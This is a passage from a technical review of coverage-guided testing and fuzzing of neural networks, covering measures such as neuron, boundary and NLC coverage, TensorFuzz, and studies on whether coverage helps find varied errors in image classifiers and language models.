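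In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones. They used DeepXplore to find images that a network trained on the correct labels classified as nine and a network trained on the altered labels classified as one. They then searched for the training images most similar to these, and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. They could trace many failures back to one known cause, but only because they had introduced it themselves and had a clean network for comparison.

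Using disagreement as the oracle misses more errors when the networks are very similar. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found a disagreement after 257 steps on average.

### Finer measures of activation

Neuron coverage treats an activation just above the threshold the same as one ten times higher. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several more detailed measures. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. For k-multisection coverage, they divide this range into k equal sections and count how many sections the test inputs reach. If sₙ is the number reached for neuron n, the coverage is

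Σₙ sₙ / (k × |N|).

Boundary coverage instead counts activations outside the range that the training data produced. If U neurons have gone above their range on at least one test input and L neurons have gone below it, the coverage is

(U + L) / (2 × |N|).

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 during training, and four test inputs give 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. If that range is split into five equal sections, the first three values reach two of them, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is 40%. The fourth value is above the range and none is below it, so boundary coverage is 50%.

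Both measures are discrete and never fall as testers add inputs. K-multisection coverage also starts low, because each neuron has only one activation per input, so one input can reach at most one of that neuron's sections. As *DeepGini* (2019) notes, this gives almost every input the same score when measured alone. With 1,000 sections, that score is about 0.1%.

But with so many sections, nearly every input can reach a new one. Ma and colleagues used up to 10,000 sections per neuron. In a digit classifier with 148 neurons, that makes 1.48 million sections. The 10,000 standard test images reached 39.7% of them, an average of 59 new sections per image. A fuzzer that saved every input with new coverage would probably have saved most of these images. With 1,000 sections per neuron, the same images reached 70.4% of the sections.

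Boundary coverage is similarly sensitive to its settings. On the same network, the test images covered 9.1% of the regions outside the training range. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by one standard deviation of its activation at each end, coverage fell to 0.3%.

Researchers have proposed many other criteria, some of which look at several neurons together.

| Criterion | What it counts | Difficulty |
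|---|---|---|
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Share of neurons that go above their training range | Ignores unusually low activations |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer | Ignores combinations |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Different combinations of the most active neurons | Can make almost every input new |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that change sign together while the rest of the first layer keeps its signs | Too slow for large networks, according to Yuan and colleagues |
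| Surprise coverage | Range of distances between test activations and training activations | Some versions compare each test with all the training data |
| Neuron path coverage | Different paths through the neurons that most influence an answer | Needs the network's weights and gradients |
| Causal coverage | Cause-and-effect relationships between neurons, found with statistical tests | Depends on inferring causes from activations |

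Top-k patterns would distinguish the clown from the red car if the nose and red neurons were among the most active. However, Ma and colleagues found 4,999 patterns for 5,000 photographs in one large classifier, even when they used only the most active neuron in each layer. If practically every input produces a new pattern, a fuzzer can't use the patterns to choose between inputs.

A criterion can also be too slow to be practical. Yuan and colleagues needed over 12 hours to calculate one version of surprise coverage for a single set of ImageNet photographs, while the faster criteria took minutes. A fuzzer guided by this version altered images only a few times in six hours. Language models have far more neurons than these image classifiers, so Ren and colleagues had to exclude the criteria that required more computation from their tests.

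### Measuring how activations vary together

Yuan and colleagues argued that dividing activations into active and inactive, or into sections, throws away too much information. They also thought that a criterion should consider how neurons vary together, because the neurons in a layer process the input jointly. Their criterion, NLC (short for NeuraL Coverage), uses covariance, which is positive if two neurons' activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. For neurons i and j it is

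cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ)(aⱼ − mean of aⱼ),

taken over all the test inputs. If i and j are the same neuron, this is the variance, which measures how widely its activation is spread. For a layer with m neurons, NLC is

(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

and the score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. NLC has no threshold or number of sections to choose, which makes it easier to apply to a new network.

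Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two test inputs give activations of (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 1. The formula counts the covariance twice, so NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1. Now add two inputs with activations of (1, 3) and (3, 1). The variances stay at 1 but the covariance drops to 0, so NLC falls to 0.5, even though the tests now cover twice as many combinations of activations.

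Kim and colleagues consider such falls a basic flaw. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which for two neurons is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance. In the example, the determinant would rise from 0 to 1. But they admit that it can also fall in other cases, takes more computation and has no fixed maximum.

Yuan and colleagues keep NLC from falling by updating it only when a new input would raise it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one neuron has activations of 10 and −10 on one pair of inputs, and 5 and −5 on another. If the tester starts with the first pair, the variance is 100, and the second pair is ignored because it would reduce the variance to 62.5. If the tester starts with the second pair, the variance is 25 and then rises to only 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments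 on real networks, the order reduced NLC by up to 10.42%.

NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't tell from a score of 400 how much is left to explore. Because it adds up contributions from every layer, a layer with unusually large activations can dominate the total. Kim and colleagues found a network in which one layer made the others' contributions negligible.

### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz most closely resembles a software fuzzer among these tools. Odena and Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, gave it a corpus, random mutations and a rule for saving new inputs, much like those in AFL. It alters images by adding random noise, and texts by deleting, adding or replacing one character. It produces only inputs the network accepts, such as images of the right size.

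TensorFuzz chooses recently saved seeds more often, because Odena and Goodfellow found this faster than choosing uniformly at random. A seed's weight in this choice shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every unit of time since it was saved.

After each run, TensorFuzz checks separately whether the input is a failure and whether it is new. To decide whether it is new, TensorFuzz treats the activations as the coordinates of a point and looks for the nearest point from an earlier saved input. If a(x) is the list of activations for input x, it saves x if

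min |a(x) − a(s)| > L, taken over all saved inputs s.

The distance is Euclidean. Unlike the furthest-point-first ranking of compiler failures, TensorFuzz only asks whether the distance exceeds a fixed limit.

Odena and Goodfellow rejected the simpler rule of saving every input that produces different activations, because almost any change to an image alters the activations slightly. They also found that TensorFuzz often works well when it compares only the network's final scores, or only the layer just before them, which reduces the computation needed.

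Some networks give slightly different results when they run the same input twice, for instance because a graphics chip adds numbers in a different order. If the difference makes the input look new the second time, TensorFuzz saves it again.

### What TensorFuzz found

The first test looked for numerical errors. Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. NaN is one of the few signs of failure in a neural network that work like a crash, because a tester can recognise it without knowing the right answer.

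Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error (NaN). TensorFuzz found an input that caused one in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient would be little help in finding such inputs, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to becoming NaN.

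The second test compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Developers often reduce precision this way to make a network smaller and faster. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then altered some of these images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations.

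Odena and Goodfellow also ran TensorFuzz for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. They looked for starting texts that made the model repeat a word too often or write one of ten forbidden words. Both TensorFuzz and random search produced repetitions, but TensorFuzz found six of the forbidden words and random search found one. They ran each method only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

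All three tests had an automatic oracle: NaN, a disagreement between two versions, or a simple check of the text. Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz only with random search, so the results suggest that guidance helped, but they don't indicate whether distance between activations works better than neuron coverage or another signal.

### Choosing the distance

TensorFuzz's results depend on the distance limit L. For example, six inputs to a network with one neuron might give activations of 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10, in that order.

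| Distance limit | Inputs saved | Number saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0, 3, 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 0, 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |

If the limit is too small, the corpus fills with near-copies. If it is too large, TensorFuzz discards small steps that could have led to something new, just as AFL can't save partial progress when a program compares all four bytes at once.

The order of the inputs can also affect how many are saved. With a limit of 1.5, the fuzzer saves two inputs if activations of 0, 1 and 2 arrive in that order, but only one if 1 comes first. With edge coverage, the order can change which inputs a fuzzer saves, but a fixed set of inputs always covers the same edges.

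*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes TensorFuzz's coverage as the number of activation clusters, where a distance limit determines when an input starts a new cluster. Yuan and colleagues tried this measure with different limits on a classifier that sorts small images into ten categories. The 10,000 test images added 55 clusters to those formed by the training data when the limit was 10, 19 when it was 20, and 9 when it was 50. With a limit of 10, the same images added 147 clusters in a second network and 37 in a third.

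When they applied the limit of 10 to a network trained on larger photographs, every input formed a new cluster. They had to raise the limit a hundredfold to get useful results.

The right limit can differ even between networks that give identical answers. In a network whose neurons use max(0, …), you can multiply all the weights and constants in one inner layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any answer, because the two changes cancel out. But distances between activations in the first of these layers become ten times larger, so inputs that previously counted as near-copies may now count as new.

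Edge coverage doesn't require such a choice, because the program's own branches divide its runs into separate cases. AFL's hit counts do require one, because somebody had to decide where each bucket begins and ends, but a fuzzer can use edge coverage without hit counts.

Even a well-chosen distance may not match differences in behaviour. If a classifier's scores for "cat" and "dog" change from 5.0 and 4.9 to 4.9 and 5.0, its answer changes, but the distance is only 0.14. If the scores change from 5 and 0 to 50 and 0, the distance is 45 and the answer is still "cat". With a limit of 1, TensorFuzz would save the second input as a seed and discard the first. If the first counted as a failure, TensorFuzz would record it but still not use it as a seed.

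## Testing neuron coverage on image and language models

A coverage signal for neural networks is useful only if it leads testers to failures they would otherwise miss. The early evidence came from adding adversarial examples to a set of ordinary test images, as Ma and colleagues did when they proposed k-multisection and boundary coverage. Coverage generally rose, which suggested that the new measures respond to errors.

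But the enlarged sets also contained more images. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) checked whether that alone would raise coverage. Their initial 5,000 test images of handwritten digits reached 61.53% of the sections in k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 68.77%, so a fair test has to compare sets of the same size. The network classified nearly 99% of ordinary images correctly, which means that images it handled well added more coverage than errors did.

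### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, approached the question from the other side. If high neuron coverage makes a good set of tests, tests built to raise it should be better than tests built without it. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards coverage. One of these methods looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

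c × L(x + δ) + |δ| + λ × Σₗ D(aₗ(x + δ), U).

L falls as the network moves toward a wrong answer, and |δ| is the largest change to any pixel. The constant c balances these two terms. In the last term, which is new, D measures how far the activations aₗ of each layer l are from a uniform pattern U, in which every neuron is equally active, and λ sets the term's weight.

Suppose one of a layer's four neurons accounts for 70% of the layer's activation and the others for 10% each. D is then 0.45. If the first neuron's share drops to 40% and the others rise to 20% each, D falls to 0.05. With four equal shares, D is zero. To lower D, the search has to activate the less active neurons more strongly, which raises neuron coverage.

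Harel-Canada and colleagues tried this on eight networks of 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four read digits, two sorted small photographs and two steered cars. They made 2,095 sets of 100 images. With an activation threshold of 0.2, the new term raised neuron coverage by 17% on average and nearly doubled it in one case. But the more weight they gave the term, the less often the altered images fooled the network.

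| Weight on the coverage term | Images that fooled the network |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

They also calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations came from the same digit classifier and the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, that classifier and attack gave a correlation of −0.67, so changing the threshold alone reversed the conclusion.

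Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two scores that researchers use to judge image generators. They found a strong positive link between coverage and naturalness in one of 64 results and a negative one in 44.

The balance of the network's answers matters more to a search for varied failures. The researchers measured it with Pielou's evenness, a score from ecology that is 1 if the answers are spread equally over all categories and 0 if they are all the same. A digit classifier that gives only two of the ten possible answers, half the time each, scores 0.30. Coverage had a strong positive link with evenness in three of 64 results and a negative link in 21. Some categories activate more neurons than others, and a search that rewards coverage drifts toward those categories. It can alter many different images and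 get the same few wrong answers from the network.

Part of this decline is unsurprising, because the search had to divide its effort between fooling the network and activating neurons, and almost any second goal could have made it worse at the first. AFL uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep, so the experiment is better evidence against coverage as a goal than against AFL's use of it. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, but they don't call it useless.

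### Coverage and better networks

Developers usually repair a network by training it further on its failures, so another way to judge a set of tests is by how much training on them improves the network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and made three retrained versions of each, using adversarial examples from a different attack for each version. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

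They first compared coverage with robustness, using the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a wrong answer. Networks with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. This comparison is rather indirect, because they ran the same test images on different networks, while a tester wants to compare different tests on one network. A network's design can also affect its coverage regardless of the tests.

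In a second comparison, Dong and colleagues checked whether the adversarial examples that raised coverage most also led to the largest gains in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any of the coverage measures.

Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result for DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer that rotates, blurs and otherwise alters images. Retraining on sets of images with higher coverage did not reliably improve the networks. DeepHunter also found fewer failures than an attack that follows gradients. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with a larger network and larger images and confirmed both findings.

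Yang and colleagues also directly tested the idea behind AFL's saving rule. They divided DeepHunter's failures into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each kind. If new coverage marks the more informative failures, retraining on the failures that raised coverage should produce better networks. None of the 11 quality measures differed significantly between the two sets of networks. The smallest p-value was 0.079, so a larger experiment might still find a modest benefit.

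Yang and colleagues also found that retraining on failures from gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, or vice versa. Shenao Yan's team had attributed this to rotation and blurring, which DeepHunter can apply and gradient attacks can't. But when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes such as brightness and contrast, gradient-based retraining still didn't repair its failures. If failures that the same repair removes count as one fault, the two methods were finding different faults, much as a second fuzzer finds bugs that the first one missed. This suggests that variety might come from using different methods. The difference may have nothing to do with coverage, since DeepHunter also alters images differently from gradient attacks.

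### Errors and variety are different things

Yan, Chen and colleagues were more positive about coverage than these other teams because they measured errors and variety separately. They built sets of 800 inputs. To study errors, they included every category in each set and varied the share of inputs that the network got wrong from 0 to 70%. To study variety, they kept that share at 50% and varied the number of categories in each set.

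The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across six image classifiers and four attacks. The last two rows are for two versions of surprise coverage, which compares an input's activations with those from the training data.

| Criterion | Correlation with share of errors | Correlation with number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
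| K-multisection coverage | −0.98 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.34 to 0.80 | −0.94 to 0.81 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | −0.60 to 0.98 | −0.78 to 0.92 |

Neuron coverage and top-k coverage always rose with the number of categories but had no consistent link with errors. Likelihood-based surprise coverage showed nearly the opposite pattern. K-multisection coverage usually fell as the share of errors rose. Yan and colleagues found that activations from the failing images were concentrated in a few sections near the ends of each neuron's range, which left other sections empty.

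Surprise coverage looks like the better guide to errors, but its success depends on the upper limit set on surprise. Testers are supposed to set this limit to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple given to a network that reads traffic signs. Yan and colleagues first used no limit. When they excluded the most surprising 2% to 10% of inputs for one network, the correlation with errors fell steadily.

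Another problem is that the correctly classified images in the sets were all ordinary ones, while many of the errors were adversarial examples, because the networks made too few mistakes on ordinary images. A criterion that only detects altered images would therefore seem to detect errors. The results for boundary coverage fit this explanation. Its correlation with errors was 0.47 or higher on all six networks when the errors came from FGSM, a quick attack that tends to change images more, but was often close to zero or negative with other attacks.

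### Errors and harmless noise in language models

Ren and colleagues separated the two effects in their 2026 study of language models. They used six models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Encoder models, such as BERT, turn text into numbers for tasks like classification. Decoder models, such as Llama 2, write text one piece at a time, and T5 combines both designs. The models sorted news stories by topic, judged whether reviews were positive, compared pairs of sentences, and translated and summarised text.

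For classification, the experiment started with 5,000 texts that the model handled correctly, in equal numbers from each category. Ren and colleagues then added one of two further sets of 5,000:

- altered copies that the model got wrong;
- copies with similar alterations that the model still got right.

In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left its answer unchanged and counted as harmless noise, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong and counted as an error. The noise set and the error set contain the same number of texts with the same kinds of changes, so any extra coverage from the error set should come from the errors.

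Comparison with the noise set suggests that coverage is not a good error detector, even though adding errors from one attack raised boundary coverage on Llama 2 from 45.0% to 67.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each set added, on average, for each type of model.

| Criterion | Decoders: noise | Decoders: errors | Encoders: noise | Encoders: errors | Combined: noise | Combined: errors |
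|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

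In decoder models, errors raised boundary coverage by 22.1 points and harmless noise raised it by 21.6. In the combined design, noise raised it slightly more than errors did. A misspelt word apparently pushes many neurons outside their usual range whether or not the answer changes.

Two rows are partial exceptions. In decoders, errors added more than twice as much neuron coverage as noise at the highest threshold. Causal coverage also rose more with errors than with noise in all three types of model, and repeated sampling suggested that this was not due to chance. Coverage therefore provides some information about errors. But the largest difference is only 2.2 points and comes from 5,000 texts combined, whereas a fuzzer has to evaluate one text at a time.

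Low thresholds failed simply because coverage was already near its maximum before Ren and colleagues added any errors. At a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 correctly handled texts already gave a coverage of 1.000 (to three decimal places) for the neurons tracked in BERT. At 0.50, coverage started at 0.999. Only the 0.75 threshold left much room for growth, with coverage starting at 0.830.

Ren and colleagues report the extra coverage from errors inconsistently. Their abstract, introduction and main finding give 0.32%, but the paragraph discussing the detailed results gives 0.28%, along with totals that don't match the table it describes. The table's entries average 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are very small, though the average includes settings in which coverage was already so high that it could hardly rise.

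The result also depends on Ren and colleagues' choice to average each neuron's activation over all the words or word pieces in a text. If an error depends on how the model processes one word, averaging over 40 words could hide most of the difference. They suggest trying selected words or layers. They also propose a criterion based on the internal values that determine how much each earlier word affects a language model's processing of the current one. They left these values out of their own measurements.

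### A score that falls as tests are added

NLC, which measures how neurons' activations vary together, did especially badly. Kim and colleagues had pointed out two problems, falling scores and dependence on the order of the inputs, and both appeared in the language models.

Adding the 5,000 errors lowered NLC on BERT, Llama 2 and T5, whichever attack produced them. On BERT, it fell from 0.193 to between 0.176 and 0.185. Ren and colleagues explain the drop by noting that a new activation lowers a neuron's variance if it is less than about one standard deviation from the mean. Altered copies of existing texts often produce activations close to those already recorded, so they tend to lower the score.

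NLC+ is the version that skips any input that would lower the score, but its score on BERT still fell from 0.672 to 0.655 when errors from one attack were added. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to NLC+'s sensitivity to input order. The score rose to 0.694 and 0.707 with errors from the other two attacks. Neither version reliably distinguished errors from noise in any type of model.

### Telling varied texts from near-copies

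The criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. One altered set was the same size as the original and the other was larger. A good measure of variety should score the original texts highest, the larger altered set second and the smaller one last.

Each of the 11 settings was tested on three models, and the scores were in the right order in 26 of the 33 tests. On Llama 2, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the original texts, 36.2% for the larger set of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one. Most of the failures came from NLC and neuron coverage at low thresholds. On translation and summarising, the scores were in the right order in 18 of 22 tests.

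A second experiment compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 divided equally between two categories. The criteria ranked these correctly in 30 of 33 tests. On Llama 2, doubling the number of texts in one category raised boundary coverage from 31.3% to 32.7%, while dividing the 5,000 texts between two categories raised it to 45.0%. Yan and colleagues had found a similar link between neuron coverage and the number of categories in image classifiers.

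### Using coverage to guide a search

Ren and colleagues also built a fuzzer for text that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. Like AFL, it sets failures aside and saves any other input that raises coverage. They gave it 1,000 starting texts and had it generate 10,000 new ones with each kind of guidance.

| Guidance | Errors among 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
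| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone made practically no difference. It added only 15 to a count that would typically vary by about 37 by chance, even if the texts were independent. All three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract and the results both give this figure, but the introduction gives 3.35%.

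Translations and summaries can't simply be marked right or wrong, so Ren and colleagues used BLEU, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text. Random changes lowered the score by 7.11%, and changes guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%.

This is the best evidence in the study that coverage can help, but it has another possible explanation. The random method altered only the starting texts, while the guided method also altered texts it had already changed and saved. Its texts could accumulate several changes, which would make them more likely to cause errors. Some might even have changed in meaning, in which case the model's new answer could be right. Comparing the guided method with a fuzzer that saved the same number of texts at random would show whether using coverage to choose them helped.

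Guidance also takes time. With all three criteria, the classification runs took about four and a half minutes and the runs on writing tasks took more than two hours. Ren and colleagues don't report how long the random method took, so it is unclear how many errors it would have found in the same time.

### Varied activations and varied faults

Someone defending neuron coverage could accept that it hardly responds to errors and still argue for using it. Edge coverage doesn't detect bugs either, but it helps AFL spread its search. If neuron coverage can distinguish varied texts from near-copies, it might help spread the search when testing a language model, with a separate oracle to find the errors.

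This is a reasonable argument for using coverage to choose seeds, because a search that stays within one category can't find a fault that affects only another category. But these experiments showed variety in inputs and categories, and varied inputs can all fail for the same reason.

Imagine a model that should recognise negative reviews but calls all four of these positive:

| Review | Topic | Cause of the error |
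|---|---|---|
| The film was not good | Films | Ignores "not" |
| The soup was not good | Restaurants | Ignores "not" |
| The phone was not good | Phones | Ignores "not" |
| The film was good for a nap | Films | Misses the joke |

If the activations depend mainly on the topic, a reviewer who uses coverage to pick three of these errors will probably get one about each topic. Those could easily be the first three, which all show the same fault. The first and last reviews would be enough to find both faults, but both are about films, so coverage may count the last as a near-copy of the first.

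None of these studies sorted errors by cause, so none measured how often this happens. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted how many images fooled a network, and Ren and colleagues counted how many altered texts did. Most of the errors in the language experiments came from misspellings and word substitutions, so a few weaknesses in how a model processes unusual words could account for a large share of them, even if the texts came from every category.

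For classifiers, testers can also get varied inputs more easily by counting how many come from each category, without looking at neurons. Open-ended writing has no ready-made list of categories, so neuron coverage could be more useful there. But the tests on translation and summarising only compared original texts with altered copies, and a program that compares the words could probably tell those apart too. Ren and colleagues did not compare the coverage criteria with a simpler measure like this.

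When Yan and colleagues built test sets from only a tenth of the categories, neuron coverage and several related criteria did rise with the share of errors. They therefore recommend starting a search from a few categories at a time. A likely explanation for the rise is that an image of a cat that the network mistakes for a lorry activates some of the neurons for lorries. Those neurons are new in a set that contains only animals, but in a set with every category, images of lorries have already covered them. Searching a few categories at a time could help a tester find confusions between categories, but not a fault that leaves the activations within the usual range for the right category.

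It is also uncertain how far the language results apply to current systems. BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 2 from 2023, and both are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Ren and colleagues found much the same pattern in models with 110 million and 7 billion parameters, but they did not test larger ones. Recording every neuron in a larger model would take much more computation and require access to the model's internal activations, which companies often don't give to outside testers.

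To test whether neuron coverage helps find varied faults, researchers would need a collection of errors whose underlying faults they already know. They could use coverage to pick 20 of these errors, pick another 20 at random, and count the different faults in each group.

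## Sorting a neural network's errors into distinct faults

In the cxxfilt experiment, developers' later fixes showed which crashes shared a bug. A neural network has no such fixes, so researchers have to estimate its faults another way.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) clustered the errors of six trained image classifiers to sort them into distinct faults. They had first measured each test set by its share of wrong answers, which did not correlate significantly with either the variety of its images or its neuron coverage. They suspected that many similar errors were hiding a real effect.

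### From errors to clusters

The team ran each classifier on its training and test images and collected the ones it misclassified. They passed these through VGG-16, a separate network trained on more than 14 million labelled pictures, whose later layers respond to features such as shapes and colours. They described each image using 512 of VGG-16's activations and two more numbers, one for the correct category and one for the category the classifier had chosen.

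Clustering works badly on lists of 514 numbers because points in so many dimensions are spread too thinly to form clear dense regions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore shortened the lists with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. They then clustered the shortened lists with HDBSCAN, the algorithm GPTrace uses for crash reports, and counted each cluster as one fault.

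Both UMAP and HDBSCAN have settings that affect the number of clusters. The team tried more than 500 combinations for each network and chose between them partly by the silhouette score. If a is an error's average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

An error with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. The chosen groupings averaged between 0.64 and 0.75, where the maximum is 1.

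| Images | Network | Errors | Clusters | Test errors in no cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 | 58 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 | 72 |
| Clothes | LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 | 101 |
| Small photographs | 12-layer ConvNet | 2,880 | 187 | 56 |
| Small photographs | ResNet20 | 3,575 | 177 | 78 |
| House numbers | LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 | 213 |

The team discarded the 3% to 9% of test errors that fitted no cluster. They acknowledge that this underestimates the number of faults, but consider it acceptable because frequent faults matter more. This step would probably remove a fault as rare as the cxxfilt bug with two crashing inputs.

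They also checked the clusters by eye, using heatmaps in which each row was an image and each column a feature. In most clusters the rows had similar patterns. But the algorithm had grouped the images by those same features, so the heatmaps and the silhouette score show only that the clusters are compact, not that the errors in a cluster have one cause.

Some clusters may represent little more than a common confusion, such as fours mistaken for nines. Each of these classifiers has ten categories, so there are 90 ways to mistake one category for another, and the two extra features make the algorithm more likely to separate them. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) gives an example in which separating errors this way would be misleading. A network that estimated where an eye was looking had never learned to recognise a gaze at the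 middle centre. It classified some of these images as "top center" and others as "top left", so one cause produced two kinds of wrong answer. Other "top center" errors had a different cause, which was a gaze angle close to the boundary between two categories.

The choice of clustering algorithm matters too. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) measured the share of faulty scenarios that the clusters covered in six case studies. With one set of features shortened by UMAP, average coverage was 76.7% for DBSCAN (an older relative of HDBSCAN), 37.5% for HDBSCAN, and 4.2% for k-means, which divides the points into a number of groups chosen in advance.

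### Varied images and neuron coverage

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used their clusters to test whether varied images reveal more faults. They measured variety by geometric diversity,

G = det(V × Vᵀ),

where each row of V contains the VGG-16 features of one image, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. For two images, G is the square of the area of the parallelogram that their two lists of features span. If the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which point in more similar directions, G is 0.36. Two identical images give 0.

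For each network, the team drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. They counted how many clusters the errors in each set belonged to and correlated that number with geometric diversity and with seven coverage criteria, which gave 30 correlations per measure.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
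| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0 |

The coverage criteria had 18 significant positive results out of 210, when chance alone would typically produce about five. Geometric diversity did far better, but its correlation with the number of clusters was still weak, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 on the first four networks in the earlier table. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the number of clusters.

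The comparison also favors geometric diversity, because the team used VGG-16 features both to measure variety and to define the faults. Images whose features are more spread out will tend to fall into more clusters, whatever caused the errors. The team checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those the networks got right. Sets that covered more of these general clusters did not cover more fault clusters. This is reassuring, but the diversity measure and the fault clusters still depend on the same features.

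In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used similar clusters to compare 15 ways of choosing test inputs. Their results were much less favourable to geometric diversity. The table shows two of their 30 settings: a steering network tested on adversarial images and a simple classifier that judged film reviews. Each figure is an average over test sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs.

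| Method of choosing inputs | Steering: errors | Steering: clusters | Reviews: errors | Reviews: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| Geometric diversity | 54.7 | 10.7 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Neuron coverage | 122.0 | 22.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Surprise (distance) | – | – | 123.0 | 2.0 |

Neuron coverage found more clusters than random choice in six of the eight steering settings, while geometric diversity did so in only two. In the setting above, however, neuron coverage found more clusters because it found more errors. Those errors were no more varied, averaging about one cluster for every 5.5 errors, compared with one for every 5.2 with random choice.

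The film review results show that an error count can be badly misleading. Choosing the most surprising reviews produced almost six times as many errors as choosing at random, but half as many clusters. A mixed method, which picked uncertain cases among familiar inputs and random ones among unfamiliar inputs, found only 34.5 errors but 7.5 clusters, the most clusters of any method in that setting.

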